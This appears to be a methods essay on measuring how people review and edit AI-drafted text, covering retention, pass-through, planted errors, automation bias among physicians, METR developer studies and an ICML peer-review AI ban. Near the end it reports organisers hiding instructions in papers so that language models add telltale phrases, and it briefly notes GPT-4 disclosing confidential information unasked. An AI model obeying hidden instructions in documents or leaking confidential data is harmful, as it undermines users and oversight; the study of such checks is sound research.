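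Nearly all of the 0.676 similarity was there without the AI, since everyone was writing about the same story, so the score doesn't show that the AI shaped most of the answer. Similarly, the Wisconsin judge agreed with the formula in most cases without seeing its recommendation. The remaining 0.034 of similarity is small enough to be chance (p = 0.086). When the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline, vocabulary overlap rose more clearly, from 0.104 to 0.128 (p = 0.003).

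Hospitals rarely have this kind of baseline for their patient messages. Among 75 health professionals in New York who had AI drafts for their replies to patients, the rate of use was 19.4%. That figure doesn't measure how much they changed the drafts they used, or whether they took ideas from the drafts they rejected.

A hospital study from 2025 counted a draft as used if it matched the final reply by at least 10%. In a 100-word reply, a greeting, a thank-you and a sign-off could reach that threshold, so a doctor who kept those but deleted all the medical advice could count as having used the draft. The measure might also miss a doctor who took the idea of a blood test from the draft but wrote the reply from scratch.

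Silent generation, in which the AI writes a draft but the doctor doesn't see it, would help to interpret the threshold. Suppose a hospital hides the draft for a random half of messages, and 12% of those replies still match the draft by at least 10%. If 30% of replies match by that much when doctors can see the draft, seeing it accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points. These figures are invented, but a hospital that already stores its drafts could measure real ones.

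### People keep more of a good draft

Even a perfect measure of retention would not measure deference, because a careful reviewer has little reason to change a good draft. Do and colleagues gave the same beginners both better and worse drafts. The model followed professional guidelines and had information about the video's context when it wrote the better drafts, and was told only to describe the scene when it wrote the worse ones. On average, participants retained 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the worse ones.

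Participants also finished in about 14 minutes with a better draft and 31 minutes with a worse one. The worse drafts contained so much repetition that participants deleted an average of 11.3 clips per session, compared with 1.1 from the better drafts. Keeping most of a good draft doesn't show that participants lost their independence, but it doesn't prove that they checked the draft properly either, since only one of 13 editors corrected the 45-degree turn.

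These percentages are not simply shares of words. Do and colleagues calculated a score for each clip:

retention = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The text part combines edit distance with embeddings of meaning and style. If an editor replaces every word of a clip but leaves its timing, playback and voice unchanged, the clip still scores at least 0.55. The voice part could not fall for any clip the editor kept, because all participants in the study used the synthetic voice.

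To check the score, Do and colleagues compared it with how long people took. The human's share of the work, as estimated by the score, had a correlation of 0.71 with completion time, slightly higher than the 0.68 for plain edit distance. Time is an imperfect measure, though, because deleting 50 repetitive clips takes a while but needs little judgement.

High retention can even coexist with direct disagreement. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, describe how 13 climate scientists used a Google AI assistant to write a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents. They measured retention by the sentence:

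retention = draft sentences with a match in the final report ÷ all draft sentences

Of 131 sentences in the draft, 123 (93.9%) had a match in the final report. A sentence counts as matched if the final report expresses the same theme, even if it takes a different view. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and they lowered confidence in human responsibility from medium to low. Buck and colleagues describe these as the two most consequential corrections, but a theme-based score can't distinguish them from agreement. The scientists also added a great deal, and 58.3% of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the draft.

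Incentives affect retention too. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment with product pitches, people whose bonus depended on quality took a median of 87% of their 3-grams from the AI, compared with 67% for people whose bonus depended on originality. People who want to look original have a reason to change the AI's words whether or not they agree with them.

### Editing the text or reacting to the label

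Reviewers may edit an AI draft lightly because it reads well or because they know that an AI wrote it. A trial can separate these explanations by varying both the text and what people know about it. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, did this with scientific abstracts. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, and analysed the work of 297. Some participants received the published abstracts, and others received versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. The researchers told some participants whether a person or an AI had written the text, and did not tell the others.

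Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work, which gave them a reason to edit carefully. The table shows the average edit distance in characters.

| Original text | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 |

When participants had not been told that an AI was involved, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, so the difference can't be deference to a known AI. A more likely reason is that they found the AI-written abstracts easier to read, since they rated them as more readable. People with doctorates did the opposite and edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily, perhaps because fluent prose impressed them less.

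Disclosure reduced the editing of human-written abstracts by 62 characters (p = 0.045) and of AI-written ones by 35 (p = 0.18). Although only the first reduction is significant at the 5% level, the trial can't show that the human and AI labels work differently. The two reductions differ by only about 27 characters, with a standard error of roughly 40. This rough calculation treats the three abstracts from each person as independent, which if anything understates the standard error.

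Reviewers accepted 71% to 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups. They compared each edited abstract with the published original but didn't rate the unedited AI versions, so the trial can't be used to estimate the review effect.

### Counting the work instead of the words

Like a log of approvals, a comparison of A with F can't distinguish an official who checked every date from one who never opened the file. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore try to measure how much of the work a person hands over. Let n be the number of steps in the work as it actually happened, and m the number that the task would have taken without AI:

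offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a person finishes a task in eight steps and uses AI for two of them. Without AI, those two would have taken three and five steps, so m is 6 + 8 = 14. The score is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. If the person also spends four steps checking the result, n rises from 8 to 12 and m from 14 to 18, and the score falls to 0.33. Checking lowers the score even if it leads to no edits.

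Padmakumar and colleagues tested the measure on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score.

It did, with an average of 0.451 compared with 0.308 (p = 0.018). The retained-code measure was also higher under time pressure, at 0.152 compared with 0.052, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental workload was almost the same in both groups.

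This is weaker evidence for the new measure than it might seem. The retained-code figure nearly tripled, and a larger study might well have found that difference significant. The groups also differed on a much simpler count, the share of steps involving AI, which was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). If every AI-assisted step had replaced six human ones, those shares alone would give offloading scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the reported results.

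The weak point is m, because none of the developers did the task without AI. Instead, GPT-5.2 wrote out how a person might have done each AI-assisted step alone. Human raters found over 85% of a sample of these simulated steps plausible. But a plausible list of steps can still be too long or too short, and the score depends directly on its length. If m in the example were 12 instead of 14, the score would fall from 0.43 to 0.33 with no change in what the person did.

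The simulation also describes an average user, so an expert who could have fixed a bug in two steps gets the same m as a beginner who would have needed ten. The score can therefore overstate how much work the expert handed over. The instructions to GPT-5.2 did not mention the time limit. A developer with one hour and no AI would probably have skipped some tests or left a feature unfinished. If the simulated person does everything properly, m will be too high in the one-hour group, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

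Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. Developers with higher offloading scores did only slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.145. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had fairly high offloading scores but still understood their code. Some in this cluster said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Excluding the cluster removes much of the evidence against the pattern, so −0.44 is a poor estimate of the correlation in a new group.

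An agency could replace the simulation with a comparison group of officials who handle similar claims without AI, and count their steps. This would give it a measured average for m, but not the number of steps a particular official would have taken on a particular claim.

### Does more editing lead to better letters?

An agency that measures how much officials edit drafts will want to know whether more editing helps. Researchers test this with a dose-response analysis, a term from medical studies of whether a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect. Comparing lightly and heavily edited letters gives a misleading answer because officials make more changes to poor drafts.

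| Invented drafts | Editing | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 good drafts | Light | 4% | 3% |
| 500 poor drafts | Heavy | 30% | 12% |

The heavily edited letters are four times as likely to be wrong as the lightly edited ones, even though heavy editing removed 18 errors per 100 letters and light editing removed one. The bias can also make editing look more helpful than it is. Hazra and colleagues found that abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted, but the people who edited most may have been the best or most motivated writers.

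Following offices over time avoids some of these problems. Suppose an agency sends AI drafts without review until June. Some offices then start reviewing each letter for an average of two minutes, others for ten, and the rest still don't review at all. Researchers could compare the groups by difference-in-differences, as in the Change.org study, but here the treatment is continuous, because review time can take any value.

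Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna set out the assumptions that such a comparison requires. The usual one is parallel trends, which means that without review, error rates in all the offices would have changed by the same amount on average. If this holds, researchers can estimate the effect of ten minutes of review in the offices that chose ten, and of two minutes in the offices that chose two.

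Suppose these effects are seven and two fewer errors per 100 letters. It's tempting to conclude that the extra eight minutes prevent five errors. But the offices that chose ten minutes may have done so because their drafts were worse. Let E(d | g) be the number of errors that d minutes of review would prevent in the offices that chose g minutes. Then:

E(10 | 10) − E(2 | 2) = [E(10 | 10) − E(2 | 10)] + [E(2 | 10) − E(2 | 2)]

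The first bracket is the effect of the extra eight minutes in the ten-minute offices. The second is selection bias, the difference in what two minutes of review would achieve in different offices. If the drafts in the ten-minute offices were so full of obvious mistakes that two minutes would have prevented five errors per 100 letters, the difference of five splits into 2 + 3. The extra eight minutes then prevented only two errors per 100 letters, and the other three are selection bias.

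To rule out this bias, researchers need a stronger version of the parallel trends assumption. For any given amount of review, the offices that chose it must have changed by the same amount, on average, as all the offices would have if they had chosen it. Data from before June can't confirm this, because no office was reviewing letters then, so the data don't show how each office would respond to review. The assumption is hard to believe if managers give more review time to the offices that benefit most from it.

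Using the amount of editing as the dose creates a further problem, because officials decide how much to edit after reading the draft. If a new version of the model produces poorer drafts in some offices, both editing and errors may rise there in the same month. Even the ordinary parallel-trends assumption would then fail, and editing could look harmful when it was preventing a larger rise in errors. Storing the drafts helps because raters can score the unedited drafts, and researchers can then compare letters whose drafts were equally good.

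The agency could avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning how many minutes officials have for each letter. That would measure the effect of review time but not of editing, because extra time can help in other ways. For example, an official might use it to phone the employer, then leave the draft unchanged but have a much better reason to sign it.

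## What happens to the final text when the draft is changed or contains an error?

Researchers can leave the review alone and change the AI draft instead. Suppose the invented benefits office wants its refusal letters to mention a charity that gives free help with appeals. Before the officials see the drafts, a computer adds a sentence about the charity to a random half of them. The officials then edit and sign as usual. The pass-through of the sentence is the difference it makes to the letters that go out:

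pass-through = share of final letters with the statement when the draft has it − share when the draft lacks it

Both groups of officials work from AI drafts, so the office doesn't need a comparison group of cases that people handle without AI. Researchers can also insert a false statement, known as a planted error, to see whether reviewers remove it. The figures below are invented.

| Statement | In the letter when the draft has it | In the letter when the draft lacks it | Pass-through |
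|---|---|---|---|
| A charity gives free help with appeals (true) | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| The correct appeal deadline | 99% | 94% | 5 points |
| A wrong appeal deadline (planted) | 40% | 1% | 39 points |

Good reviewers keep what is right and remove what is wrong, so pass-through should usually be high for correct content and low for errors. An official who approves everything has a pass-through of 100 points for both, and one who discards every draft and writes a new letter has a pass-through near zero for errors. The correct deadline is an exception, with a pass-through of only 5 points, because officials nearly always add it if the draft omits it. It helps to report the share of final letters that include the deadline when the draft includes it and the share when the draft omits it, as well as the difference. Retention would count only the first share.

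When a draft letter states an amount of money, researchers can measure the pass-through by dividing the average change in the final figure by the change they made to the draft. If they raise the drafted benefit by $20 at random and the average final figure rises by $15, the pass-through is 0.75. Unlike the weight of advice, this measure doesn't require officials to record a first figure of their own.

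### Doctors who sent the errors on

In a simulation study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

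PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that only five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis. Even so, 15 of the 20 said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

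Between 35% and 45% of physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the message but left the error in. Those four would look like active reviewers in a log of edits.

The figures are imprecise because the study had so few physicians. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 41% and 85%. Everyone also saw the same faulty drafts, so the study measures a catch rate but not pass-through. This distinction hardly matters for a misspelt drug, because few physicians would introduce the same typo themselves, but it matters more for the two missed emergencies. To measure pass-through for the emergencies, researchers would have to give some physicians a draft with the right warning. They would need a group with no draft to find out whether the faulty draft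 made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

### Wrong advice for a random half of doctors

Qazi and colleagues did randomise the errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations for the same cases, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of them.

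Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the average loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. Physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted it. If that rate also applied to the faulty cases and the errors harmed only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, their average loss was roughly 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points. The estimate is rough because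 a physician who spotted one error might also have stopped trusting the good advice.

The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44. If physicians dropped out of the two groups for different reasons, the comparison could be somewhat biased. The participants also wrote their own answers after reading the advice. People could defer more when editing a finished draft, because an error stays in the text unless someone removes it.

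A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested 72 physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received the erroneous output, so the trial tests a remedy and does not replicate the earlier result.

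The traffic light may also work better in a trial than in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so other models had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a single category, so readers had much less to check than they would in a letter.

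Evidence from law comes mostly from court cases rather than experiments. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed 114 cases in which lawyers' filings contained AI hallucinations, such as invented citations. Half of the 129 firms involved were solo practices, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers made up another 39.5%. We can't conclude that lawyers at small firms review AI drafts less carefully, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings firms of each size make. The cases also exclude errors that lawyers removed before filing and errors that nobody noticed afterwards. A trial like Qazi's in a law firm or a benefits office would avoid both problems.

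### A catch rate is not a review effect

Suppose officials catch 64% of the errors in the invented office's drafts. To get from there to the review effect, the office also has to know how common each kind of error is, how much harm it does and how many new errors the officials introduce. Let Y now stand for the harm to claimants in dollars. Then:

review effect = harm from errors introduced − harm from errors caught

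For each kind of error, the harm that the caught errors would have caused is the number of drafts with the error × the share caught × the harm per error. In this invented example, 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain one error, and an official who catches it always corrects it properly.

| Kind of error | Drafts with it | Caught | Harm of each | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong job title | 80 | 60 (75%) | $10 | $600 |
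| Wrong refusal | 20 | 4 (20%) | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| **Both** | **100** | **64 (64%)** | | **$12,600** |

The uncorrected drafts would have done $60,800 of harm, so officials catch 64% of the errors but prevent only about a fifth of the harm. Suppose they also introduce an error into 1% of the 900 sound drafts, with an average harm of $1,000. That adds $9,000, and the review effect is:

$9,000 − $12,600 = −$3,600

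Review therefore helps a little. If the vendor then improves the model so that both kinds of error are half as common, the officials perform as before and still catch 64% of errors, but they prevent only $6,300 of harm. They also spoil some of the 950 sound drafts, which causes about $9,500 of harm. The review effect is now about +$3,200, so review does more harm than good even though the catch rate hasn't changed.

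Reviewers can introduce many errors, as the law students did in the Los Angeles trial, adding at least 39. A planted-error study can measure introduced errors if raters also check reviewers' changes to the sound drafts. Few would think to do this if the aim is to see who finds the planted errors.

### Would reviewers catch the same errors at work?

Planted errors are often much more frequent than real ones. Biro and colleagues put errors in 4 of 18 drafts (22%). Qazi and colleagues put them in half the cases, and in the radiology experiment 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. For comparison, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which paediatricians judged most of GPT-4's replies to messages about teenage patients factually correct. In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked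 for.

Rare errors may be harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts in their study made physicians less vigilant. If so, a physician who meets one serious error in several hundred drafts could be even more likely to miss it. Being in a study may also make physicians read more carefully, because they know researchers will check their work, or less carefully, because no real patient will get the reply.

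Errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot than those a model makes. A researcher may choose a wrong deadline that looks odd, for example, while a model's mistake may look plausible in the letter. An agency could instead ask raters to find real errors in its archive of AI drafts and plant those in similar cases. It would have to keep updating the collection, because new models can make errors that are harder to check.

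To make the test realistic, the agency could tell officials that it sometimes plants errors, then plant them rarely and in live drafts. Once an official signs the letter, the software would record whether the error is still there and restore the correct text before the letter goes out. Someone would have to make sure the correction always works and the official's other edits still make sense around it.

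The test is slow if planted errors are as rare as real ones. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, the agency needs about 96 planted errors. If it plants one in every 100 letters, it needs nearly 10,000 letters, and more if some officials catch far more errors than others. The agency could randomly assign some offices to have errors planted in 1% of drafts and others in 5%, to see how quickly the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

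### When the model varies the draft by itself

An office may not need to plant anything, because the tool can write different drafts for the same claim. Suppose it writes two drafts for each of 1,000 refused claims, shows the official the first and stores the second (a form of silent generation). In 300 of the claims, exactly one draft mentions the charity. Both drafts come from the same model, instructions and file, so their order is random.

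| Invented result for the 300 claims | Claims | Final letters that mention the charity |
|---|---|---|
| The official saw the draft with the charity | 150 | 126 (84%) |
| The official saw the draft without it | 150 | 24 (16%) |

The pass-through is 68 points. In the other 700 claims, either both drafts mention the charity or neither does, so they can't be used for the comparison.

The same method can measure how often the model's own errors reach the final text, if raters check both drafts against the file. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because both drafts will contain it. If the model always misreads the rule on part-time work, for example, the office will need planted corrections to find out whether officials notice.

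If the official can influence the draft by asking for another or writing his own instructions, it is no longer as good as random. Researchers should therefore use the first draft from standard instructions, even if the official later discards it. The method also fails if the vendor has fixed the model's settings so that the same file always produces the same text.

Model updates create variation on a larger scale. Suppose a vendor replaces the model overnight, and errors rise from 10 to 16 per 100 drafts. Over the same weeks, errors in the final letters rise from 8 to 12 per 100. Dividing one change by the other gives the pass-through of an additional error:

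(12 − 8) ÷ (16 − 10) = 0.67

The calculation depends on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time as the update. The date of the update can be treated as random if neither the office nor its workload influenced it and officials didn't know it was coming. The update is a poor natural experiment if the vendor redesigned the screen on the same day or the office asked for the update because of a surge in difficult claims.

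A model update can also change the drafts in several ways at once. *Legal Hallucination* tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known and harder to verify. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that the experiment used the free versions of ChatGPT, so lawyers with paid tools might see a different pattern.

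If a law firm's final briefs got worse after such an update, we wouldn't know whether lawyers were missing more errors because the drafts contained more, because each brief took longer to check, or because each citation was harder to look up. The 0.67 in the example would combine all three effects. A firm could at least separate the effect of the update from that of other events by running both models for a month and randomly choosing which model's draft each lawyer gets, much as the pension experiment assigned people to different versions of GPT.

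It is unclear whether anyone has completed a study of reviewers that uses paired drafts or a sudden update. The Princeton experiment measured what the models wrote, but no lawyer reviewed the drafts.

### Separating one feature from the rest of the text

Even randomly assigned drafts can differ in several ways at once. Drafts that mention the charity may also be longer and kinder, so if officials miss more wrong deadlines in them, the extra length could be the reason. To isolate one feature, researchers can rewrite a single sentence by hand, but this becomes impractical across thousands of varied letters.

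*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) offers a statistical method for this problem. Its main example uses biographies of candidates for the US Congress, which 1,886 people rated from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer. Imai and Nakamura wanted to know whether a military background made people warmer towards a candidate. People saw randomly chosen biographies, but those that mentioned the military could also differ in education, family and length.

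The method uses an open model, one whose inner workings anyone can inspect. It has four steps:

1. The model writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word.
2. Researchers save the model's internal representation of each text, a long list of numbers from which the model produces the words. In this case they used 4,096 numbers per biography from Llama 3.
3. They show each person a randomly chosen text and record the response.
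4. A neural network condenses the numbers into a summary of everything else in the text that predicts the response. Researchers then compare texts that have similar summaries but differ in the feature.

The summary is needed because the full list of numbers shows whether the biography mentions the military. Two texts with identical numbers would be the same text, leaving nothing to compare.

Let T be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the person's rating. The network predicts a rating with the feature, m₁, and one without it, m₀. A second model estimates p, the probability that a text with this summary has the feature. The estimated effect is the average over all ratings of:

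m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁) ÷ p − (1 − T)(Y − m₀) ÷ (1 − p)

The first two terms are the predicted effect. The other terms correct it using people's actual ratings, and give more weight to texts that, judging by their summary, were unlikely to have the feature they had. Suppose a military biography is rated 4 points above its prediction. If p is 0.5, the correction is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. If p is 0.01, the correction is 400, and a few such texts can ruin the estimate. Values of p close to 0 or 1 are therefore a sign that the texts with and without the feature are too different to compare.

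Imai and Nakamura estimated that a military background raises ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods, which represent the text with a different language model, gave −4.3 and +45.7. Their estimated probabilities were all below 0.01 or above 0.99. The true effect is unknown, but a 45-point increase from one line in a biography is hard to believe. In simulations where the true effect was known, the new method's confidence intervals contained it about 95% of the time, even with only 1,000 texts.

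That success depends on an assumption called separability, meaning that someone could change the feature without changing anything else in the text that affects the response. When the simulated feature overlapped with another topic that affected ratings, every method did badly, including the new one. In a benefits letter, the sentence about the charity probably meets this assumption, but the decision to refuse the claim does not, because nobody can change a refusal to an award and keep the same reasons.

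Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, suggest defining a feature broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. An agency could study "a refusal with its reasons" as one feature, but it would then learn nothing about the reasons separately. Using an experiment on whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong, they also found that an argument's effect depended on its position in the text. Officials might catch a wrong deadline in the first paragraph but miss it on page three, so a pass-through measured at one position may not hold at another.

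The method also assumes that the representation fully determines the text, so researchers have to switch off the model's random choice of words, which the paired drafts rely on. Readers must also agree on whether a text has the feature. That is easy for a charity's name but harder for a kind tone, and Imai and Nakamura extend the method to features that people perceive differently.

The method is also harder to apply to reviewers because an official needs a draft about the claim in front of him, whereas anyone can rate any candidate's biography. Researchers would have to generate several drafts for each claim, choose one at random and account for differences between claims. Imai and Nakamura studied people who read and rated texts, so the method still needs to be tested on people who edit them.

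Closed commercial models are an obstacle because the companies that run them usually give customers the text but not the model's internal representation of it. The companies can also change a model without notice, so researchers may be unable to produce the same draft again. Imai and Nakamura (2026) show a partial workaround in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*. They had two open models repeat 75,324 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and used the models' representations of the posts. An agency could do the same with stored drafts from a closed model, as long as the open model repeats them exactly.

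Ordinary embeddings take less computing but are a less dependable substitute. In the Weibo study, one set of embeddings gave results similar to the new method's. Another set suggested that users whose posts had been censored were less likely to be censored again, while the new method found that they were more likely. Agencies that already run an open model on their own computers, as Colorado's labor department did in its trial, could save the representation when the model writes the draft.

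## What can be compared when nobody works without AI?

An office where everyone uses AI can still randomise review or change the drafts. The assistance effect is harder to measure there, because measuring it requires H, the letter an official would have written without AI. Few people may be willing to work without AI, and those who are may have used it for years.

### How an experiment loses its human-only group

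METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem with software developers (METR, 2026). In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Its second study began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers described each task they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

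| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second study, the ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, the 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second study include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because many of the people and tasks that would have shown a large gain never entered the study. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

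Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. Across all ten tasks, that is a saving of 27.5%. If she submits only the seven, the study will find a saving of 5%. The random assignment is still sound, but it applies only to the tasks she was willing to do by hand.

Developers also abandoned some of the tasks METR told them to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the tasks they finish without AI will look quick, and AI will look less useful. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

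METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second study, which probably made refusals more common. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the increase to developers' rising expectations of AI. The study didn't vary pay at random, so we can't tell from it how many developers would have stayed for $150.

METR has proposed running a shorter, more intensive experiment that pays developers more. It has also proposed giving everyone the same tasks so that nobody can hold any back, although these may not be tasks people would choose to do with AI. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

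Researchers can also estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR did this from records of people's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. The estimates imply that the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper bound, and its individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three. People may also use an agent for jobs they would never have done by hand, so the estimates can count hours as saved that nobody would have worked.

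An agency has more control than METR did, because it can choose the claims and tell officials to handle them without the drafting tool. But it may not be able to stop officials from using other AI. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers over six months and randomly gave half of them Microsoft's Copilot, which is built into email and document software. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The paper acknowledges that workers in either group could have been using ChatGPT or other AI tools. The 1.3 hours is therefore the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already had, which may be smaller than the effect of having AI compared with having none.

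### What a forbidden tool can tell us

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tested a ban on AI in 2026. The conference asks researchers to review one another's papers, so here the people called reviewers were writing their own reports, not checking an AI draft. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe an experiment with two rules:

- The conservative rule banned language models from every stage of reviewing.
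- The permissive rule allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors had agreed to either rule for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 10% of these to the conservative rule and left the rest under the permissive one.

| Average result per paper | Conservative rule (1,686 papers) | Permissive rule (15,191 papers) |
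|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clearly more than chance. The senior researchers who oversaw the process also rated reviews of papers under the permissive rule 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings fell to 0.04.

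The organisers also randomised reviewers, assigning 1,008 people to the conservative rule and 912 to the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The permissive group's scores were 0.002 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Their reviews were 199 characters longer but were not rated as better.

The two experiments may disagree about quality because they compare different people. Reviewers who had asked for the permissive rule could review only papers under that rule, so moving a paper to the conservative rule also changed who might review it. If these reviewers wrote better reviews, ratings would be higher under the permissive rule even if AI made no difference. The comparison of randomised reviewers avoids this problem because everyone in it had agreed to either rule. But it leaves out the 34% of reviewers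 who preferred the permissive rule, and they may resemble the developers whom METR lost.

Many reviewers reported breaking the rules in an anonymous survey. Under the conservative rule, 22.5% said they had used a language model. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule prohibited. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers telling any language model to add two telltale phrases to its output. This check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative rule, but it could detect only some kinds of use, so the low figure is not evidence that most reviewers complied.

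Comparing people by the rule they were given, whether or not they obeyed it, is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It correctly estimates the effect of imposing the rule on people like these, including the effect of their disobedience. A conference needs this estimate to choose a rule, but it doesn't measure how AI changes a review. If everyone had ignored the rules, the two groups would have produced the same reviews, even if AI had transformed every one.

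If researchers know how much the rule changed behaviour, they can adjust for rule-breaking with the same division as at the $5,000 cutoff:

effect of using AI = effect of the rule ÷ difference in the share of people using AI

This gives the average effect for reviewers who use AI only when it is allowed. It doesn't apply to those who would use it even if it were banned, or to those who would never use it. It also assumes that nobody uses AI because it is forbidden, and that the rule affects reviews only by changing who uses AI. The last assumption would fail if, for example, the ban made reviewers feel watched and so read the papers more carefully.

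At ICML, the gap in AI use between the two rules depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In the survey, it is 91.5 − 22.5 = 69 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, software that tries to detect AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews from the randomised conservative group as human-written and 35.4% from the permissive group, a gap of only 12.8 points.

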